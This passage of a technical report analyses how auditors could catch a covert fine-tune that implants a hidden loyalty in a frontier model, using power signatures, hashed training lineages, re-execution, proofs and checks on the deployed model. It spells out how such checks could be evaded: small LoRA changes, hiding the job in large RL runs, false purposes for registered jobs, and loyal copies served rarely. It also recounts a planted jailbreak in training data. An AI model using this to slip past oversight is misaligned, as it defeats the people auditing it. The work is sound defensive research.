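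A base-rate calculation shows how little the label narrows the search. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that people submitted more than 28,000 jobs to one production cluster in a week. The busier of the two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* logged about 25,000 GPU jobs a week, so the number isn't unusual. Suppose that 20% of 28,000 jobs are honest training and that one more job is the covert fine-tune. Suppose also that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, which they measured on 30-second windows, apply to whole jobs. The chance that a flagged job is the covert one is

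covert jobs flagged ÷ all jobs flagged

The program correctly flags 5,538 of the 5,600 honest training jobs and mistakenly flags 685 of the 22,399 other jobs. With 6,223 honest jobs flagged, the chance that any one alarm comes from the covert job is about 1 in 6,300. The table compares this with an inference cluster that has the same number of jobs and no honest training.

| | Research cluster | Inference-only cluster |
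|---|---|---|
| Honest training jobs | 5,600 | 0 |
| Other honest jobs | 22,399 | 27,999 |
| Covert fine-tunes | 1 | 1 |
| Honest jobs flagged | 6,223 | 857 |
| Chance that a flagged job is covert | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 870 |
| The same chance with a perfect classifier | 1 in 5,600 | Certain |

A better classifier would greatly improve the search on the inference cluster, because each false alarm it removes is one fewer honest job to investigate. On the research cluster, even a perfect classifier leaves 5,600 honest training jobs on the list. The 20% share of honest training jobs is an assumption, but a lower share wouldn't make the method work. If only 5% of jobs were honest training, the chance that a flagged job is the one being sought would be about 1 in 2,200, and a perfect classifier would improve it to 1 in 1,400.

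The size of the job doesn't narrow the list much either. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster that a single language-model project used. It associates fine-tuning there with jobs on 3 to 16 servers of eight GPUs each. A 64-chip job would use eight servers, which is in the middle of that range. An auditor could rule out jobs on 17 or more servers, but those were only 3.3% of the jobs.

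On a research cluster, signatures are more useful for checking labels that rule out training. An attacker might register the fine-tune as an evaluation or log its server as broken or idle. The auditor can run the classifier on those entries alone, where a training signature contradicts the record. In the example, this leaves 685 false alarms and one real one, or about 1 real alarm in 700. The auditor should be able to settle most of the false alarms quickly by reading the job's code and checking whether it wrote new weights. An attacker who knows about this check has to register the job as training, and the auditor can then inspect the data and the resulting checkpoint.

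Mixed sites, where the rules allow some fine-tuning, fall between the two settings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their detector would pick up the permitted jobs too. Telling which run produced a rhythm, and how large that run is, would then require measuring energy, and those measurements have errors.

### What nobody has tested

No one has yet tried any of these detectors on a real facility with thousands of GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data. They plan to measure real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but did not have the equipment when they wrote. They based their model of training on published measurements, but built their model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against recordings. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher.

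The chip-level studies used real hardware, but on a small scale. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight GPUs, and the two current-sensor studies used a single H200 each. The model in Kimpson's study had 168 million parameters, and the example model has about 6,000 times as many. Kimpson also didn't test one sensor on several GPUs at once, which an auditor would probably want to do to avoid paying for a sensor on every chip.

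At real sites, operators also smooth the power draw before it reaches an outside meter, because large training jobs can cause swings big enough to endanger the grid or damage equipment. Ardestani and colleagues report that smoothing completely removed the training pulses from the load of a Meta cluster. A meter at the site entrance might therefore miss even an undisguised training run, and nobody has measured how much of the signal would remain at the rack level.

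Researchers could check some of this without renting a cluster by running a rhythm detector on the recordings that Vercellino and colleagues have published, which include a LoRA fine-tune on 64 GPUs. The recordings contain no covert jobs, however, and none of the four detector studies compared two fine-tunes that differed only in their training data.

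## Checking where the deployed weights came from

A hidden loyalty has no effect until the weights that carry it reach users. An auditor can therefore trace the training jobs that produced the deployed weights and leave most of the cluster's GPU-hours unexplained. The model's lineage is the recorded chain of checkpoints, data and code from the random starting weights to the deployed model. If that record is complete and true, someone may still have run a covert fine-tune elsewhere on the cluster, but its output isn't in the deployed model.

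A lineage check also moves the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show where the weights came from. Weights without a documented origin fail the check however little compute went into them, whereas a compute balance requires the auditor to notice 450 GPU-hours among 216 million.

### From checkpoint to deployed model

The check relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give an auditor the hash of a checkpoint as a commitment, which doesn't reveal the weights but prevents the developer from later passing off a different checkpoint as the original.

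A lineage check could work like this:

1. The program that launches a training job records the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the settings, including the random seed that fixes the order of the data. When the job ends, the program adds the hash of the resulting checkpoint. Somebody outside the developer's chain of command receives each hash immediately, so nobody can rewrite it.
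2. Before a release, the developer lists the jobs that led to the model.
3. The auditor loads a job's starting checkpoint, confirms its hash, and re-executes the job on the declared data.
4. The auditor compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer declared.
5. The auditor compares the hash of the last checkpoint with the hash of the weights on the servers that answer customers.

What the auditor finds depends on how the attacker went about it:

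| What the attacker does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Swaps in a loyal copy at release | The served weights' hash is not in the register |
| Fine-tunes between two declared jobs | One job's final hash differs from the next job's starting hash |
| Registers harmless data but trains on other data | The re-executed job gives different weights |
| Registers the loyalty data under a false purpose | Everything matches |
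| Poisons the data of a declared run | Everything matches |
| Puts the loyalty in a hidden prompt | The weights match, and the prompt is a mismatch only if the register covers prompts |

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

The procedure comes from work on stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that they had trained it. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data went into each step, a history that a thief with only the final weights lacks. A verifier then reruns some of the steps.

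The thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim that its starting weights were random and happened to perform well. Jia and colleagues therefore require the starting weights either to pass a statistical test of randomness or to come with their own proof. In their experiments on two image classifiers, the test detected training after about seven steps in the smaller network and one in the larger. They call the linked proofs a "chain of trust", and a lineage is the same idea applied to a product.

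To save compute, the verifier re-executes only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. That makes sense against a thief, who has to fake large changes. A loyalty fine-tune probably changes the weights much less than the training before it, so the same rule would steer the auditor away from it. The scheme also assumes an opponent who wants to avoid the cost of training, but someone implanting a loyalty is willing to pay for 450 GPU-hours.

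Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to show which data produced the weights, even if it has plenty of compute to spend on deception. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Their auditor has three inexpensive tests:

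- A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. The auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint "remembers" its declared data, using about 1% of that data.
- The hash of the dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the data, which stops a developer from inventing a dataset afterwards to fit the weights.
- An unusually large jump between two checkpoints suggests undeclared training, so the auditor re-executes that segment.

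The new tests used as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any re-execution. To see whether the tests would reveal undeclared data, Choi and colleagues secretly added either 5% extra computer code or 50% extra web text to a single segment. The memory test missed both, because the auditor can't test for text they have never seen. The jump between checkpoints exposed the altered segment, and re-executing it confirmed the mismatch.

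Choi and colleagues concede that an attacker who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection. They also say the method can't yet spot backdoors or small direct edits to the weights. A loyalty fine-tune adds a modest amount of data in one place, so the method as published would probably miss the example job.

### Why a small job is now easier to check

Both schemes take samples because repeating a whole frontier training run would require too much compute. Repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would use 43% of the example cluster's quarterly compute, while repeating the example job takes 450 GPU-hours.

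If the developer ran 10,000 jobs of that size in a quarter, re-executing all of them would take 4.5 million GPU-hours, about 2% of the cluster's total for the quarter, and cost $9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But most of those jobs would be ablations and trials whose weights weren't used in the release, so the auditor can skip them. If 50 jobs lie between the pre-trained model and the release, re-executing those would take 22,500 GPU-hours, or 0.01% of the total, and cost $45,000. The figure of 50 is a guess, but even 500 would cost only $450,000. Re-executing a larger update of 10^23 FLOP would add about 93,000 GPU-hours, or 0.04% of the total.

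A smaller fine-tuning job is harder to see in a compute balance but takes less compute to repeat. To make the job hard to repeat, the attacker has to put the loyalty into a very large run such as pre-training, where later training may gradually remove it.

The developer has to keep the starting checkpoints and data until a release, because nobody knows in advance which trial will end up in the product. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. Choi and colleagues exclude it because the model writes the training data during training, so the developer can't commit to that data beforehand. The developer could save the model's answers and their scores, and the auditor could then rerun every weight update but regenerate only a sample of the answers. But sampling could easily miss an attacker's changes to a few answers or to the grader.

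### A short stage between two declared ones

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a related case in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model but never sees the weights. The system divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and commits to hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer can later have any block rerun inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with. The system slowed training by 11% to 36% on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

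The customer picks blocks at random after the provider has committed to the hashes. If the provider tampered with 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the customer checks ten, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the provider tampered with only one block, the same ten checks have a 1% chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues note that a sensible attacker would therefore tamper with as few blocks as possible. A loyalty fine-tune is one short stage in a long training history, so an auditor who tests random segments of that history will probably miss it.

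The auditor therefore has to check every link between stages by confirming that the hash of each job's starting weights matches the hash of the previous job's final weights. This doesn't require running any training. Reading a 2-terabyte checkpoint at 2 gigabytes per second and hashing it as it arrives takes about 17 minutes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds the same requirement into a cryptographic proof that ties each training step to fingerprints of the weights before and after it.

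Once every link matches, an attacker can't insert an undeclared stage between two declared jobs and has to hide it inside one of them. If the auditor re-executes all the small jobs in full, the attacker can hide it only in the large runs, which the auditor can only sample. The developer also has to deposit the hash of each base model before it knows what it will later need to explain, because, as Choi and colleagues point out, anyone can fake a history by declaring that training started from the finished weights.

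### How closely a repeated run has to match

Training a model twice in the same way rarely gives identical weights. Chips add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding, and the resulting differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on their smaller image classifier, as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1%. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave an error of about 95%.

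Auditors therefore re-execute short segments and accept a small error. Choi and colleagues measure it as

error = distance between the repeated and declared weights ÷ average distance the two runs moved

Suppose an honest fine-tune moves the weights by 10 units and a repeat of it lands 0.1 units away, an error of 1%. If the auditor tolerates 2%, the honest job passes. If an attacker adds a hidden loyalty to the same job, moving the weights another 10 units in a different direction, the error jumps to about 80%.

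An honest repeat of a large reinforcement-learning stage that moves the weights by 1,000 units might be off by 10. Adding the same loyalty raises the discrepancy only to about 14 units, or 1.4%, which the auditor would accept. The auditor should therefore insist on checkpoints close enough together that a loyalty would be large compared with how far the weights move between them.

A LoRA change may be detectable from its structure even when its size doesn't reveal it. In a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, patternless rounding noise spreads over 4,096 independent directions, and the strongest holds only about 1/32 of the noise's overall size. A rank-16 LoRA change has just 16 directions, each with roughly a quarter of the change's size. Standard matrix software could therefore detect a LoRA change about an eighth as large as the noise, and the 10-unit loyalty in the last example would stand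 out. Real noise probably has some pattern, which would weaken the test. An attacker can also avoid the test by training all the weights, which takes about a third more compute.

A better solution is to remove the noise. If the software always adds numbers in the same order, a repeated run matches bit for bit and the auditor can compare hashes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. On the example job, that would be 7 to 37 extra GPU-hours.

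The overhead could be higher for a trillion-parameter model, whose layers must each be spread over several chips. The chips then exchange large amounts of data within the server, and making those exchanges repeatable with current settings reduces bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss.

### A faithful repeat of a harmful job

As with a job registered under a false purpose, re-executing a poisoned run confirms only that the declared data produced the declared weights.

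Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The developers of DeepSeek R1 used the text in training, and it let users bypass the model's safeguards. An auditor who had re-run the training would have reproduced that weakness and passed the model. The tamper-proof record of all training data in Davidson's Plan A would help an investigator trace the text, but somebody would still have to recognise it as harmful.

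Tracing the lineage of the deployed weights does reduce the data an auditor has to check. For 50 jobs of 81,000 conversations each, an AI monitor would read about 4 billion tokens, at a cost of around $4,000 if a million tokens cost $1. The auditor can therefore screen all the data in these jobs, whereas a search of the whole research cluster could only cover samples. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, as in Lamerton and Roger's small samples, it would raise about 81,000 false alarms. But a separate loyalty job contains thousands of suspicious conversations, so the auditor could compare the share of flagged conversations in each job and read ten from each, which would take one person about a day.

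This works much less well when only a small fraction of the documents in a large declared run are poisoned, because the monitor's false alarms would far outnumber the poisoned documents.

### Fine-tuning on rented chips

An attacker who copies the weights and fine-tunes them on rented chips leaves no trace in the developer's compute records, but still has to bring the result back. The merged model is about 2 terabytes. A rank-16 LoRA is at most about 16 gigabytes, if its matrices are under 1% of the size of the weights, and the attacker can merge it after it arrives. Either way, the modified weights must be loaded onto the servers that answer customers, and the register has no parent for their hash. If those servers refuse to load weights that can't be traced through the register, the swap fails for the same reason as one prepared in-house.

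The attacker might instead register the rented job as an ordinary in-house fine-tune, with its real data and a false purpose. The job would pass re-execution, but an auditor comparing the register with the scheduler's records job by job could spot 450 registered GPU-hours with no chips allocated to them. The attacker could cover this by running a dummy job of the right length, but that would leave records inside the company after all.

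These checks work only if at least one copy of the list of approved hashes is out of reach of every executive who might order someone to add an entry.

### Designs for auditors who trust nobody

Several proposals from 2026 try to make such records trustworthy even when the developer is hostile. Their designers had rival states in mind.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic and must produce any part the verifier later requests. The devices also rewrite spare fields in the data packets and adjust the packets' timing, to prevent anyone from hiding messages in either.

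This would record when a checkpoint with a hidden loyalty arrived from rented chips, or moved from a research site to the site that serves customers. It wouldn't reveal the fine-tuning itself, and it would record nothing if the attacker trained and deployed the model in the same building. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and a feasibility estimate. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they leave re-execution to others.

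Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published to attract criticism, describes a system built around such devices. He doubts that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, are enough to catch covert development. As an example of rules that states might agree on, he suggests that developers commit to hashes of all checkpoints, their intermediate training data, and everything else used to run the model, which would cover hidden prompts. Developers would also need approval before deploying any model, even internally.

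When the verifier challenges a hash, the developer feeds the original data into an isolated room in its building. Each side's computers repeat the work there, and nothing leaves the room until they agree. Missing data, or data that doesn't fit its hash, counts as an outright failure. If the repeated work gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate. Otherwise a dishonest developer could blame a malfunction, or an honest one could be accused because of one flipped bit.

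Nobody has built the full system. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototypes of physical network taps.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the isolated room, because they let a developer prove that a committed procedure, applied to committed data, gave a committed result without revealing the data or the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to do this for pre-training. They estimate that a proof of concept is about 36 months away, and their performance figures are targets that nobody has measured. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it would exclude many frontier models and some of the late training stages that an attacker would most like to target.

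Existing proof methods can handle small fine-tunes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves one LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. At that rate, a fine-tune of 1,270 steps would take 88 hours to prove. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the example job would take about 6,800 hours to prove on one chip, or 15 times the job's own compute. That would be practical for a few dozen jobs, although larger batches could make proving much slower. The proof also uses whole-number approximations in place of the chip's own rounding, so it doesn't establish exactly what the chip did.

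### The model that customers actually use

The last step is to check that the running service uses the approved checkpoint. Under Davidson's Plan C, the problem arises at this step, because customers may not get the model that the company audited.

Secure enclaves can sign a statement identifying the model that produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that Google's and Amazon's services for running models don't offer this to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature. The technology exists in their data centres for other purposes, and the survey estimates that companies could comply with a law requiring such statements within two to three years.

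Without enclaves, the auditor can take recorded answers and re-execute them with the approved weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that this can be a strict pass-or-fail test if the developer also records how many requests the chip was processing at once, which is one extra number per step. Looser comparisons are risky. Jin and colleagues found that at the 16-bit precision common in AI, honest errors in re-executed answers were large enough for an attacker to exploit. Using 32 bits reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that requires less computation, in which the server commits to a record of its calculation and reveals a few entries on request.

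Sampling answers works poorly against a loyal copy that serves only a few people. If one request in a million goes to that copy, re-executing 3,200 random answers has about a 0.3% chance of including one of its answers. Checking the weights in every server's memory is more reliable. The chip fingerprints that Shavit proposed would record the example job only about twice during training, but they are more useful here because a deployed model stays on its chips. A merged loyal copy on 64 chips for 30 days would leave about 192 fingerprints that match no approved checkpoint.

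*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a stricter approach, which limits what the servers can do. Given a frozen copy of the weights and code, ordinary inference can be split into pieces that each need only a small input and a small amount of compute, but frontier training cannot. One author estimates that a large training run would exceed the proposed limits by a factor of at least a million.

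That margin is much smaller for the example job. Suppose the limit allows a million tokens per piece, or about 2 megabytes of input. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the example model processes about 17 trillion tokens, which is 17 million times the limit. The example job is about 200,000 times smaller, so it processes 81 million tokens, only 81 times the limit. Lamerton and Roger's fixed trigger took 896 samples, which at 1,000 tokens each would fit in a single permitted piece.

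An attacker could try to split the example job into 81 pieces, but each piece would have to load the weights from where the last one stopped. For full training of a very large model, those weights take up 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times the input limit. With LoRA, the attacker needs to carry over only about 16 gigabytes, or 8,000 times the limit, and a rank-1 LoRA would reduce this to about 500 times. The paper's argument is about frontier training, where the limits still leave an enormous margin. Against a small loyalty job, keeping the weights frozen matters more than the limits, because if the auditor happens to test an answer from altered weights, it generally won't reproduce from the approved ones.
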